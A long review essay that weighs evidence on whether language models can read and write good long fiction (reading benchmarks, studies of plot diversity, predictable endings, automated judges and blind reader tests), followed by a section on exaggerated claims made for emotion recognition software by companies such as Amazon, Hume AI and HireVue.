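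A sample pair on the NoCha website concerns a character who tries to work out which portal a key opens. She can't, because the "key" is really the cure for a poison. The pair tests what Elkins calls revaluation, since a model that takes the word "key" literally may well get it wrong.

GPT-4o did best, with 55.8%, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 49.4%. The commercial models averaged 59.8% on pairs that one or two sentences could settle, and 41.6% on pairs that required reasoning about the whole book. Elkins relies on this difference, but it is not very precise, because Karpinska and colleagues determined how much of the book was needed for only 121 pairs, and one or two sentences could settle just 15 of those.

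Human readers judged 97.4% of individual claims correctly. If their errors were independent, they would judge both claims correctly in about 95% of pairs ($0.974^2 = 0.949$). The models of 2024 were still far below that rate.

*NovelQA* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,305 questions about 89 novels. When models had to write their own answers, GPT-4 got 46.9% right and Claude 3 Sonnet 53.7%. GPT-4 correctly answered 63.9% of the questions that needed one piece of evidence, but only 32.8% of those that combined several. However, the novels averaged more than 200,000 tokens and GPT-4 could take only 128,000, so the researchers cut off the ends of books that were too long. Some of GPT-4's mistakes may be about passages it never received.

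The third test, TLDM, has no answer key. Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues (2025), in *Too Long, Didn't Model*, had seven models summarise 40 novels, report where each character was last seen, and estimate how much time passes in the story. They then compared each model's answers about the whole book with the answers it gave chapter by chapter. Elkins cites their conclusion that none of the models remained stable beyond 64,000 tokens. But the result depends on the task, as GPT-4.1's similarity scores (from 0 to 1) show:

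| Length of novel in tokens | Summary | Characters' locations | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 32,000 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 64,000 to 128,000 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Over 128,000 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.38 |

GPT-4.1's summaries were as consistent for the longest books as for the shortest, but its scores on the other two tasks fell as the books got longer. Its scores for characters' locations were poor at every length. TLDM measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a model scores well if it repeats the same mistake and loses points if it corrects one after seeing the whole book.

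Evidence on newer models is thinner. Fiction LiveBench gives a model part of a story and then a question about it. According to danjcleary's blog post *Do long context windows actually work?*, Grok 4 had the best results, with Gemini 2.5 Pro not far behind. OpenAI's o3-pro did well up to 120,000 tokens but worse at 192,000. These models are from 2025, and the results don't cover GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, so they can't show how well the models that Zierstek and colleagues tested as writers would do as readers.

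Perfect reading scores would not show that a model can write a good novel, since many people can follow a mystery without being able to invent one. Poor reading scores are more informative, because a model that loses track of where a character is will probably contradict itself when it writes. This weakness matters less if the system keeps a separate list of characters and clues. Elkins acknowledges that NoCha doesn't isolate surprise or inevitability, and that NovelQA doesn't isolate revaluation.

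### What a prompt draws out

When a model writes a dull story, the cause may be a limit of the model or the way someone used it. Elkins recognises both possibilities. She and Chun had trained GPT-2 and GPT-3 further on the work of individual authors, adjusted the settings and worked with the output interactively. In several later studies, researchers typed a generic request into a chat window and kept the default settings. She compares the first approach to a trained jazz musician and the second to a tourist with a phrasebook. Preliminary results from her laboratory's study of complete machine-written novels also suggest that the same model writes markedly different fiction depending on the prompt, the workflow and how people access it.

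A bad story shows only that one method failed. To support the claim that a model can't write a good novel, researchers would have to try many prompts, outlines and revision methods and judge the best results. Few have tried further training. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) found that research using narrative theory to generate stories relied almost entirely on prompting, and that researchers had used further training only for understanding stories.

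Elkins suggests several reasons why chat models might write blandly. Safety training may discourage conflict, instruction training may reward literal compliance, and companies may prefer output that offends nobody. She presents these as hypotheses because her early experiments differed from the later studies in many ways. The results on open mysteries fit the idea that assistant training contributes to the problem.

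The premise that models fail at long fiction also needs better evidence. Elkins relies largely on short stories, reading tests and reviews, such as one that found an "eerie placidity" in an AI-assisted novella from 2023. No study she cites asked people to read complete novels by current models and say whether the twists surprised them and made sense afterwards. Such a study would test narrative causation directly if readers named their suspect halfway through, then rated at the end how well the solution fits.

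Elkins writes that the current limits are "unlikely to be permanent", which worries her. A system that could move people with a novel could also manipulate them, so she regards the flatness of machine-written fiction as an accidental safeguard. The safeguard is probably weak, because a persuasive message rarely needs to be as long as a novel.

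## How machine-written stories compare with human ones

Most direct comparisons of human and machine fiction use short stories or excerpts, not novels. They test whether machine-written stories resemble human ones in measurable properties, such as the number of subplots or how hard the ending is to guess, or whether readers who don't know the author like them as much as human stories. A story can pass one test and fail the other, since many readers enjoy a romance with an ending that is easy to guess.

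The models of early 2026 still fall short under the first meaning, but under the second, readers often prefer machine writing, at least in passages of a few hundred words.

### Plot and theme

*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) starts with 10,272 published short stories from Books3, the same pirated collection that Meta used. Gemini 2.5 Flash worked out a writing prompt from each story. Five models then each wrote a story from every prompt: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The stories average about 4,750 words.

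The researchers tested whether plot and narration alone could distinguish machine-written stories from human ones. GPT-5.1 compared the six versions of 100 stories and proposed questions with fixed answers, such as how often the story jumps in time. Gemini 3 Flash answered 304 such questions about every story, and its answers agreed well with people's on a sample of 240 (kappa 0.84). The researchers then dropped 47 questions about style and trained a classifier on the remaining answers. Its F1, averaged over the human and machine categories, was 93.2% on prompts it had not seen. A program that always answered "machine" would be right five times out of six but would score only 45% on this measure.

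Some of the largest differences were:

| Property | Human stories | Machine stories |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator explains the theme | 52% | 77% |
| No subplots | 57% | 79% |
| Protagonist's own choices resolve the plot | 46% | 69% |
| Morally ambivalent protagonist | 59% | 38% |
| Emotion conveyed through bodily sensations | 38% | 81% |
| Emotion named outright | 29% | 8% |

The last two rows are surprising. Writing teachers tell students to show emotion instead of naming it, and the models' stories do this far more consistently than those of published authors. Where an author might write that a character felt afraid, a model is likely to describe a tight chest and a cold sweat. Yet the models' narrators tend to spell out the theme, which goes against the same advice.

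Russell and colleagues also found that surprises in human stories force a deeper reinterpretation of earlier scenes than those in machine-written stories. This supports Elkins's point about revaluation, though the stories were about 5,000 words long and a language model judged the depth of reinterpretation.

None of these properties identifies a machine by itself. For example, more than half of the human narrators also explained the theme. The classifier works because it combines many small differences, and those differences remain after editing. When the researchers had Gemini rewrite the clichés and purple prose in 278 of its own stories, the classifier's score fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%.

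The comparison somewhat favors the human stories. They had gone through revision and an editor's selection, while the models wrote theirs from one prompt. Unselected first drafts by people might be more similar to the models' stories.

Earlier studies found similar weaknesses in older models. D K and Hatzel (2026) report in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* that Tian and colleagues (2024) sorted machine-written plots and film summaries from Wikipedia into seven types of story arc, and found that models overused some of them. Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2024) adapted a psychological test of creativity to fiction, and the models scored far below expert writers. Russell and colleagues cite an experiment by Nina Beguš (2024) in which human stories had more emotional ambiguity and more unexpected twists than stories by GPT models.

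### Narrative diversity

Narrative diversity is how much stories written to the same prompt differ from one another. Readers have to compare several stories to see it, because they can't tell from one whether a model keeps writing the same story.

D K and Hatzel collected 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum for amateur fiction, with two human stories for each. The stories were 200 to 300 words long and had at least 100 upvotes. The two writers for each prompt had posted within 15 minutes of each other, so neither was likely to have copied the other. Ten models wrote two stories per prompt. They included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, as well as smaller open models.

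Scoring creativity directly is unreliable, so the researchers instead asked which of two stories had a narrative closer to that of a reference story written to the same prompt. Two people judged each of 100 such sets of three stories and agreed 86% of the time. For the full 53,240 sets, software extracted each story's themes, events and outcome and measured their similarity. This method matched the human judges 82% of the time.

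When the reference story was by a model and one of the two candidates was by a person, the software judged the human story closer to it only 9% to 17% of the time, depending on the model. That could just mean that people and machines write differently. But when the reference was by a person, the software still judged the human candidate closer than the machine one only 31% of the time, so a person's story usually had more in common with a machine's story than with another person's.

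This sounds like a compliment to the machines, but it follows from their lack of variety. Treat each story as a point in space. Let human stories lie at a typical distance $\sigma_h$ from their centre and machine stories at a typical distance $\sigma_m$ from theirs, with the two centres $d$ apart. The average squared distances are then

$$\text{human to human: } 2\sigma_h^2 \qquad\qquad \text{human to machine: } \sigma_h^2 + \sigma_m^2 + d^2$$

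A machine story is closer on average to a person's story than another person's story is whenever $\sigma_m^2 + d^2$ is less than $\sigma_h^2$. If a model always writes stories near the human average, they will therefore resemble most people's stories more closely than those people's stories resemble one another.

The *StoryScope* measurements fit this pattern. Human stories lay about 33.2 units from their centre and machine stories about 27.4 from theirs, while the centres were only 6.6 units apart on average. The square of the machine distance plus the square of the gap between centres is about 794, less than the square of the human distance, about 1,102, so a human story would usually be nearer to a machine's than to another human's. The classifier could still separate the two groups because the small shift between the centres was consistent.

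Russell and colleagues also report that the human version was the rarest of the six for 58% of prompts, compared with 17% expected by chance. I give this figure less weight than the distances because machines wrote five sixths of the stories in the collection, which gives any machine-like story more near neighbours.

The similarity between machine-written stories isn't just a matter of one author's habits, because stories by different companies' models also resembled each other. Comparing stories by the same model couldn't show this, since the human stories came from two different people, and two stories by one person might also be alike.

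The usual ways of making machine-written stories more varied did little. D K and Hatzel showed each model all the earlier machine-written stories for a prompt and asked for one as different as possible, but the new stories were still much closer to other machine stories than to human ones. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 had a clear effect on only one of the three models they tried, a version of OLMo 3 7B not yet trained on people's preferences, so such training may be part of the reason machine stories are so alike.

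Machine-written stories also repeat details such as character names. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports a small blind test of methods for reducing name reuse. Three readers, including the paper's first author, compared 44 pairs of stories. Only one method, in which additional AI agents review the draft, produced stories that they significantly preferred to the unmodified ones, and that result rests on nine decided pairs. Varying the names also does not make a plot less formulaic. Elkins cites a study by Rettberg and Wigers of 11,800 stories by GPT-4o-mini. The study's title describes the pattern as favouring "stability over change".

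### Predictable sentences

Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, looked for the same blandness in individual sentences. Sui gave 28 open models stories cut off partway through, had each model write the next sentence, and compared that sentence's average surprisal per token with that of the author's own. The stories came from *The New Yorker* and a collection by workshop writers.

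The authors' sentences were two to four times as surprising to the models as the models' own. But some of that gap is unavoidable. If $q$ stands for the author's choices and $p$ for the model's probabilities, then

$$\text{surprisal of the author's text} = H(q) + D(q \parallel p), \qquad \text{surprisal of the model's text} = H(p)$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty in each writer's choices and $D$ is a penalty, never negative, for the mismatch between them. Suppose the author and the model were equally unpredictable, at 3 bits per token, and the mismatch added another 3. The author's text would look twice as surprising, even though the author was no less predictable than the model.

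Sui recognises the problem and relies more on a second measure, which compares a sentence's probability with and without the preceding story. By this measure, the models' sentences depended more on the preceding story than the human ones did. The measure still favours the models somewhat, since they generated their sentences using those probabilities. Sui reports that a check with a separate evaluating model supported the result.

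An experiment by Ilinykh and colleagues, described in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026), provides further support. People and five models, including Claude 4.5 and GPT-4o, wrote stories for sequences of film images. Three of the models scored the human stories and the other models' stories by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the evaluator is choosing between. Qwen3-VL's perplexity was 13.6 on human stories and 3.1 to 4.3 on other models' stories. Because it didn't score its own stories, familiarity with its own writing can't explain this gap, although models may share habits. The human stories also scored higher on an overall measure of coherence, at 0.50 compared with 0.32 to 0.45, so rambling alone doesn't explain why they were less predictable.

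Sui's results again point to the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. For Gemma 3 4B, the surprisal ratio was 2.2 before this training and 3.9 after it. For Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B, the ratio hardly changed, so the training does not always have this effect. The effect was also smaller in larger versions of several models, and Sui tested no large commercial model.

Less predictable writing is not necessarily better. Sui found average correlations of between 0.07 and 0.11 between surprisal and quality, so surprisal accounted for about 1% of the variation in quality, though Sui calls the link strong. The quality scores also came from a program, not from readers.

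### Predictable endings

A story can have surprising sentences and an obvious ending. Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Spoiler Alert*, therefore measured how long a story keeps its ending in doubt. Their method, 100-Endings, works as follows:

1. Show a language model, Qwen3-32B, the first 10% of a story and have it write 100 separate endings.
2. Have a second model, Qwen3-8B, compare each ending with what really happens in the rest of the story. A similar mood or theme doesn't count as a match.
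3. Record the share of endings that don't match, which the researchers call the no-rate.
4. Add a sentence to the visible text and repeat, until the model has seen 99% of the story.

In the invented novel in which Nina's brother Tom turns out to be the murderer, if only 3 of the 100 endings at an early point match what happens, the no-rate is 0.97. If 80 match by the time Nina checks the petrol gauge, the no-rate falls to 0.20, and the last chapters hold little suspense. In John Updike's "Snowing in Greenwich Village", where a married man walks a guest home, 45 of the 100 endings still failed to match what happens after 91% of the text.

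The researchers averaged the no-rate over each story, and separately over its last fifth:

| Stories | Whole story | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 0.765 | 0.607 |
| Tell Me a Story (workshop writers) | 0.693 | 0.311 |
| StoryStar (amateurs) | 0.656 | 0.375 |
| Ten top models | 0.630 | 0.215 |

Over the whole story, the models' writing was only slightly more predictable than the amateurs'. The big difference came near the end, where about four in five predictions matched the machine-written stories and about two in five matched those from *The New Yorker*. The researchers report that neither length nor genre explains how the groups ranked in predictability.

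The reader in this experiment is Qwen, a language model, which may exaggerate the gap. If models tend to write the same stories, Qwen will predict another model's ending more easily than a person's, whether or not a human reader would find it predictable. But Qwen may also have been trained on some of the *New Yorker* stories, which would make their endings easier to predict and the gap smaller.

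Checks with human readers were limited. Five expert annotators rated the tension in six machine-written stories, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the no-rate, below the 0.89 or so needed for statistical significance with only six stories. The second model's verdicts matched the majority of three annotators 68% of the time, nearly as often as two annotators matched each other, but that mostly shows how subjective the task is. The researchers also acknowledge that an ending can be unpredictable because it makes no sense.

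### Planning for tension

Sui, Zhu and colleagues then tried to make models keep their secrets longer. A model first reads or recalls an admired short story and breaks it into seven beats, noting what happens in each and which technique makes it work. It adapts these beats to a new idea, writing down what to reveal, what to withhold and how the stakes rise. Only then does it write the story. The table shows the no-rates on 32 prompts, and how much of the distance to *The New Yorker* the planning covered:

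| Model | Whole story, before and after | Gap closed | Last fifth, before and after | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.606 → 0.749 | 90% | 0.137 → 0.340 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.611 → 0.697 | 56% | 0.185 → 0.296 | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.694 → 0.740 | 65% | 0.329 → 0.443 | 41% |

The researchers' claim that planning closed roughly half the gap refers to the last fifth of Sonnet 4.6's stories. Planning also helped the other two models there, though GPT-5.2's improvement was not statistically significant when measured across the whole story. The choice of model mattered about as much as planning, since GPT-5.2's endings without planning were nearly as uncertain as Sonnet 4.6's with it.

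Planning might also make stories more varied if it borrows beats from many different stories, but a fixed planning template could make them alike in a new way. Some writers raised this worry about Fabula, a planning tool that Google DeepMind developed with 42 expert writers (Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues, *Fabula*, 2026). Fabula divides stories into scenes and beats, and these writers questioned whether such structures suit every storytelling tradition.

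### Automated judges

Hiring people to read thousands of stories is expensive, so developers often have a language model grade them. EQ-Bench, a widely used creative-writing benchmark, has Claude Sonnet 4 score stories on 22 criteria, such as prose quality and emotional complexity. When Sui, Zhu and colleagues ran it on their story collections, the scores out of 100 were 83.8 for GPT-5.2, 82.9 for Claude Opus 4.6, 82.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 78.6 for stories from *The New Yorker*.

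The paper's introduction says professional fiction loses to "low-quality AI generations", but the machine stories in this comparison came from the benchmark's top models. The judge did rate *The New Yorker* far above the workshop writers (60.9) and the amateurs (45.8). It seems able to recognise competent prose but less able to distinguish it from good fiction.

The criteria may be one reason. None measures tension directly, and one gives credit for following instructions, which a *New Yorker* author never received. Language models also tend to favour writing like their own, and they may also give more weight to style than to plot. In *Style over Story* (Jung, Choi and colleagues, 2025), six models, including GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, chose 20 requirements for a story from a list of 200 that was divided equally among style, events, character and setting. They picked requirements about style 1.78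 times as often as requirements about events. A model with these priorities could easily give a high score to a story with a weak plot, although choosing a plan isn't the same as grading a story.

There is reason to doubt the benchmark because expert readers who compared passages blind rejected what models wrote from a prompt. Rejecting it only because it disagrees with *The New Yorker*'s reputation would be circular. Automated judges are more dependable on narrow questions, such as which of two plots is closer to a third, where researchers can check their answers against people's.

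### Blind tests with readers

The most careful test of readers' preferences is *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025). They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing, and paid them $75 per excerpt of up to 450 words to imitate 50 acclaimed authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. The writers received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed account of what should happen.

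GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions. The researchers also trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passage to be imitated. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated readers then compared human and machine excerpts without knowing which was which, and the writers never judged their own work.

The results appear as odds ratios, where a number above 1 favours the machine:

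| | Expert readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, style | 0.16 | 1.06 |
| Prompted models, quality | 0.13 | 1.82 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o, style | 8.16 | 16.65 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o, quality | 1.87 | 5.42 |

These ratios look more dramatic than the choices behind them. The study divides the odds of choosing the machine's excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. If readers choose the machine's excerpt with probability $p$, then

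$$\text{OR} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

The odds ratio of 8.16 for style corresponds to experts choosing the fine-tuned model's writing 74% of the time, not eight times out of nine. They chose it for quality 58% of the time. General readers chose it 80% of the time for style and 70% for quality.

A companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), reports that experts preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of cases when the models worked from a prompt, but preferred the machine's in 62% after fine-tuning. Both papers show the same reversal. The 62% is slightly higher than the other paper's 58%, probably because the two count the judgements differently.

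Fine-tuning seems to have worked partly by removing clichés. A commercial detector flagged 97% of the excerpts from prompted models as machine-written, but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models. Training a model and generating a novel's length of raw text cost a median of $81 per author, though a person would still have to turn that text into a book.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether a machine can invent a story, because the instructions specified the events and readers compared how well each side wrote them up. The human writers were also imitating someone else rather than writing in their own voices. Each fine-tuned model produced only one excerpt, so the thousands of judgements cover just 30 pieces of machine writing. Still, fine-tuned GPT-4o did better than the human writers on quality for 28 of the 30 authors, so a few lucky excerpts are unlikely to explain the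 result.

A *New York Times* quiz reached far more people. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that more than 86,000 readers took it and 54% preferred the machine's passages. According to the blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026), Claude chose the human passages and then wrote its own versions. The blogger found some of the human samples weak. The quiz had five pairs of passages, so a different selection could have changed the result, however many readers took part. FlowingData (2026) adds that short, isolated passages don't demand sustained coherence.

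Readers of published fiction usually know, or think they know, who wrote it. *Know Your Author* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 250 people read short fiction labelled as human-written, labelled as AI-written or not labelled. Average ratings were 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label, and the differences were not statistically significant. But with roughly 85 people per group, the margin of error on the gap between the human and AI labels is about 0.4 points, so the AI label could still have lowered ratings by as much as it did in the experiments on empathic advice.

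### Why the results differ

Who supplied the plot explains the conflict between these findings better than length does. The models did best with readers when the researchers or a human passage had already determined what would happen, and their stories looked least human when the models had to decide that themselves. Length can't fully explain the conflict because D K and Hatzel found a lack of diversity in stories of 200 to 300 words, which are shorter than many of the excerpts that readers preferred.

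Readers in a blind test also see only one pair of stories at a time. An editor who reads hundreds of submissions would notice if a model's stories all had the same structure, but these readers can't, so they may prefer a machine's story even when the model's output severely lacks variety.

Judgments of machine-written stories also depend on the reader. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that lay judges mostly explained their choices by flow and clarity, while experts discussed voice, imagery and the characters' inner lives. The lay judges also agreed very little with one another about quality (kappa of about 0.1). *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) compares five datasets and argues that conflicting results make sense once researchers model what each reader looks for. A model's smooth prose may please readers who want an easy read but bore those who want a distinctive voice.

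Finally, the studies use different models. The careful tests with readers use GPT-4o and other models from the same period, while the studies of plot, diversity and tension cover models from late 2025 and early 2026. Newer models, prompted well, might do better with experts than GPT-4o did, but they evidently still tell similar stories. None of the studies tests whether models fine-tuned on one author also invent plots like that author's, and none covers models released since the spring of 2026.

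### What people ask for

People already read machine-written fiction, and some may not know they are doing so. Russell and colleagues report that detection software flagged nearly 20% of a sample of 14,000 self-published Amazon novels as largely machine-written. In March 2026 the publisher Hachette withdrew the horror novel *Shy Girl* after software flagged about 78% of its text as machine-written. Detectors make mistakes, so these figures are estimates.

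Some people use chatbots to generate stories for themselves. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) analysed 573,453 English-language conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which users of a free website had agreed to share between April 2023 and May 2024. A language model classified the conversations, and its labels closely matched the researchers' labels on a sample of 300. About 34% of the conversations involved fiction, including role-play. Of the fiction conversations, 49% were fan fiction and 27% were sexually explicit.

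Two percent of the people who asked for fiction produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. Counting only one conversation per user lowers the share of fiction from 34% to 7.1%. The website's users were probably not typical, since the site belonged to a community for machine-learning developers and required no account.

The heaviest users often wanted the same story again. One person made more than 30 similar requests about Meredith Lexington, a news editor who travels back to the 1990s to stop her parents' forced marriage. The details changed a little each time: a magic scarf, a different school, a murderer who turns out to be another character's father. Gupta and colleagues think some users repeat requests because they are dissatisfied, but many enjoy the variations.

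Such users also write long, specific prompts, unlike the one-line requests in many experiments. They supply much of the plot themselves, which is the part that models do worst. And someone who asks for many versions of the same time-travel romance may not mind a predictable ending.

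## Which claims have been called exaggerated, and by whom

Many scholars think that sellers of emotion recognition software exaggerate what it can do. A company that buys the software can't easily check the output, because its customers and employees rarely tell it what they felt, so it has to rely on the seller's description. Someone who asks a chatbot for a story, by contrast, can read it and decide whether it is any good.

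A claim about a system is exaggerated if the tests behind it support only a weaker claim. It may still turn out to be true, but nobody has shown that yet. A test measures how well a system predicts one kind of label, under certain conditions, on a certain task. Sellers can go beyond it in any of these respects:

- They claim to detect what people feel, after testing only expressions or observers' impressions of them.
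- They claim accuracy in everyday life, after testing in a laboratory.
- They claim a general ability, such as emotional intelligence, after testing one narrow task.

### Expressions sold as feelings

Amazon's description of its Rekognition software confuses expression with feeling. Kate Crawford, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute at New York University, quotes Amazon's claim that the software could identify "all seven emotions" and construct "a timeline of the emotions of an actor" in her 2021 article *Artificial Intelligence Is Misreading Human Emotion*. But an actor playing a grieving widow may not feel grief, and software that analyses the film can measure only the performance. Crawford describes a similar Microsoft feature as "perceived emotion detection", which is a better name for what such software learns to predict.

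Tech Monitor quotes the chief executive of Emotion Logic's parent company, who described an AI engine that can relate to "what the person really feels" as well as to what the person says. To support this claim, Emotion Logic would have to compare the engine's output with speakers' own reports of their feelings, since El-Tawil and colleagues found that agreement with listeners can be a poor guide to what speakers report.

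### Laboratory scores and everyday uses

Researchers make exaggerated claims too. Mattioli and Cabitza describe a paper by Chowdary and colleagues that reports accuracies of 94% to 98.5% for four neural networks and emphasizes the benefits for online teaching, internet banking, medicine and security. Those accuracies are for CK+, a collection of facial expressions recorded in a laboratory. A bank's customers may be badly lit and looking away from the camera, and FaceReader's results on film stills showed that accuracy in such conditions can be much lower than in the laboratory.

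In *Unrequited Emotions*, Wong, Talat and colleagues (2026) measured how often research on speech emotion recognition uses test data that doesn't match its stated purpose. They drew a random sample from 959 papers in leading journals and conferences, discarded those that weren't mainly about the subject, and recorded the motivations and datasets of the remaining 88. About 64% of the papers used at least one of six popular datasets, four of which contain acted speech. Sixteen papers gave health care, nearly always mental health, as a motivation, and eleven of those used almost entirely acted speech for testing. The most common motivation was to make voice assistants and similar systems respond better, but none of the six datasets was built for that purpose, and people express themselves more subtly to a chatbot than to another person.

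Researchers have a decent reason to reuse old datasets, since this lets them compare their results with earlier ones, and a sentence about depression in a paper's introduction is not a sales pitch. The survey shows that most of these papers contain no evidence on whether the systems work or fail on patients, which is a problem if a company later cites their accuracy when selling a screening tool.

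Hume AI offers a current commercial example. In November 2026 the company's product page, Hume AI's *Turn human expression into measurements your AI can use*, included job interviews among the uses, with the software "highlighting moments for closer review". As evidence of quality, Hume cited the highest overall AUC among 11 systems on 32 public speech datasets. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen clip with a given label gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clip without it:

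$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{with}} > s_{\text{without}})$$

Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Hume's page gives the company's rank but not its score, and the best of 11 systems could still be mediocre. The page also gives no test result for real interviews, where candidates are nervous and trying to make a good impression. Hume doesn't state an accuracy for interviews, so any exaggeration is only implied, but a recruiter could easily assume that the ranking applies to interviews too.

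The labels raise a similar problem. Hume AI's *Expression Measurement API*, the documentation for its current product, lists 413 possible names for expressions in speech. The popular datasets in the survey by Wong and colleagues each have at most about ten emotions. If Hume's 32 datasets are similar, Hume can have used them to test only a small part of its list.

### General abilities from narrow tasks

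Hume AI made its best-known claim in March 2024, when it announced "a first-of-its-kind conversational AI with emotional intelligence" in *Hume Raises $50M Series B and Releases New Empathic Voice Interface*. Psychologists' tests of emotional intelligence cover what causes emotions and how to manage them, but the announcement describes narrower skills, such as using a person's tone of voice to tell when they have finished speaking and adjusting the reply to how they sound.

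For AOL's 2024 article *Are you 80% angry and 2% sad?*, a journalist tested Hume's system by saying "I love you" as spitefully as possible. The system scored the sentence 1 out of 1 for love and 0.642 for adoration, and thanked the journalist for the kind words. Alan Cowen, then Hume's chief executive, replied that the model understood tone but had probably never heard anyone say those words that way. One sentence from an amateur actor is weak evidence, and Hume has newer models. Still, the result resembles Sun and colleagues' finding that other models were most accurate on conflicting signals when the words were the reliable signal.

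Claims about hiring went further, because they concerned a person's suitability for a job. HireVue, which sells video interview software, gave candidates what it called an "employability score". Ask The Headhunter's *Don't fall for A.I. video interview during COVID crisis* quotes an *MIT Technology Review* article reporting that no strong peer-reviewed studies supported judging candidates by posture or facial expression. Even if the software detected every smile correctly, scoring candidates on smiles would require evidence that people who smile more are better employees.

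Similar claims have been made for classroom software. In a 2021 essay in *Nature*, which Mind Matters' *AI Prof Sounds Alarm* quotes at length, Crawford described 4 Little Trees, a program from Hong Kong that assigned pupils to categories such as happiness and anger while they worked, gauged their motivation and forecast their grades. These are three separate predictions, and accuracy on one would be little evidence of accuracy on the others, since a pupil can look miserable and still do well.

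Claims about fiction can also go beyond the tests. In their 2026 paper *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, researchers at Pageshift Entertainment compared their novel-writing model with its rivals only on first chapters. The word "towards" is an honest qualification, because without it the title would overstate what they tested.

### Inaccurate, ill-posed or harmful

Critics of emotion recognition often raise objections that sound alike but call for different remedies. If the systems are inaccurate, better data and models could fix them. If a voice or face doesn't contain the information needed to identify an emotion, no amount of data will be enough. And if an accurate system would still harm people, improving it could make matters worse.

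Mattioli and Cabitza found all of these objections in their review of 96 papers and sorted them into criticisms of the psychology, the ethics and the reliability of the labels. They argue that the labels would be a problem even if the psychology were sound and every use were fair. Labels customarily need a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.800 to count as reliable, and values below 0.667 are too low to use. Mattioli and Cabitza report that only one of the face datasets they examined, the Radboud Faces Database, exceeds 0.800.

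Even that exception is doubtful. Radboud's figure is a raw agreement of 82%, without the correction for chance that alpha includes. With eight equally common expressions, people would agree 12.5% of the time by chance, so the corrected figure would be about

$$\frac{0.82 - 0.125}{1 - 0.125} = 0.79$$

The gap between kinds of dataset matters more than the exact threshold. Two collections of posed faces had kappas of 0.76 and 0.78, while EMOTIC, which uses everyday photographs and 26 categories, had a kappa of 0.31. The longer list of categories explains some of that gap, but the labels are evidently more reliable for posed faces than for everyday photographs.

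The review also explains how bias can enter through the people who label the data. In an experiment by Hutchings and Haddock, participants with more implicit prejudice were more likely to categorize racially ambiguous angry faces as Black, and rated the anger as more intense when they did. A system trained on such ratings would learn the prejudice, even if the same people supplied more labels, and a test that used the same kind of labels would score its biased answers as correct.

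Edward Kang, a media scholar at New York University, mainly objects that the task is poorly defined. In *Alexa, Am I Happy?*, an NYU Steinhardt interview about his research on speech, he points out that scientists don't agree on whether an emotion is a feeling, a bodily response, a brain state or some combination. Yet training a machine learning system requires a definite label for every recording. Developers have traditionally hired actors to shout for anger or sound cheerful for happiness, and the system learns to recognize those performances. The correct answers therefore depend on what a few developers and actors believe each emotion sounds like. Kang calls the results caricatures and worries that they exclude people who express emotion differently, such as some autistic people.

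This is a strong argument against claims that software can detect anger itself. It is weaker against software that predicts which word listeners would use for a voice, since that requires only listeners, not an agreed theory of emotion. Developers also rely less on actors than they used to, now that collections such as MSP-Podcast contain large amounts of natural speech.

Kang's other objection applies however accurate the software is. He studied call centres that evaluate operators on whether they sound pleasant enough and pay bonuses to those who do. This gives managers another way to control operators, who have another demand to meet. Even if the software measured pleasantness perfectly, operators would have to sound pleasant all day, whatever they felt. Kang recommends leaving emotion recognition out of consumer products, or at most offering it as an optional feature for fun.

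Crawford's criticism is more historical. She argues that engineers adopted Paul Ekman's short list of emotions because it suited their methods, without noticing how much psychologists disputed it. In Quartz's *Amazon and Microsoft claim AI can read human emotions*, she calls this a "guileless acceptance" of suspect research. Crawford was a principal researcher at Microsoft, one of the companies whose claims her institute was criticizing. By 2019, according to Sophos News (2019), she was calling the field's foundations "markedly shaky", and AI Now wanted to keep the software out of important decisions about people's lives. In her 2021 essay she accused companies of using the pandemic as a pretext to bring unproven tools into workplaces and schools, and called for regulation.

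Two more recent articles question where the emotion categories come from. *The Infopolitics of feeling* argues that facial emotion recognition revives a pseudoscience that ranked groups of people by their capacity for emotion, and that it builds in one "correct" way to express feelings. On this view, a system that labels a disabled person's face "neutral" is enforcing that norm as well as making a mistake. *Labels and Emotions Machine Learning's Scientific Objects* argues that machine learning changes the psychological categories it borrows, so discrediting Ekman's theory would not be a complete critique of the software built on it.

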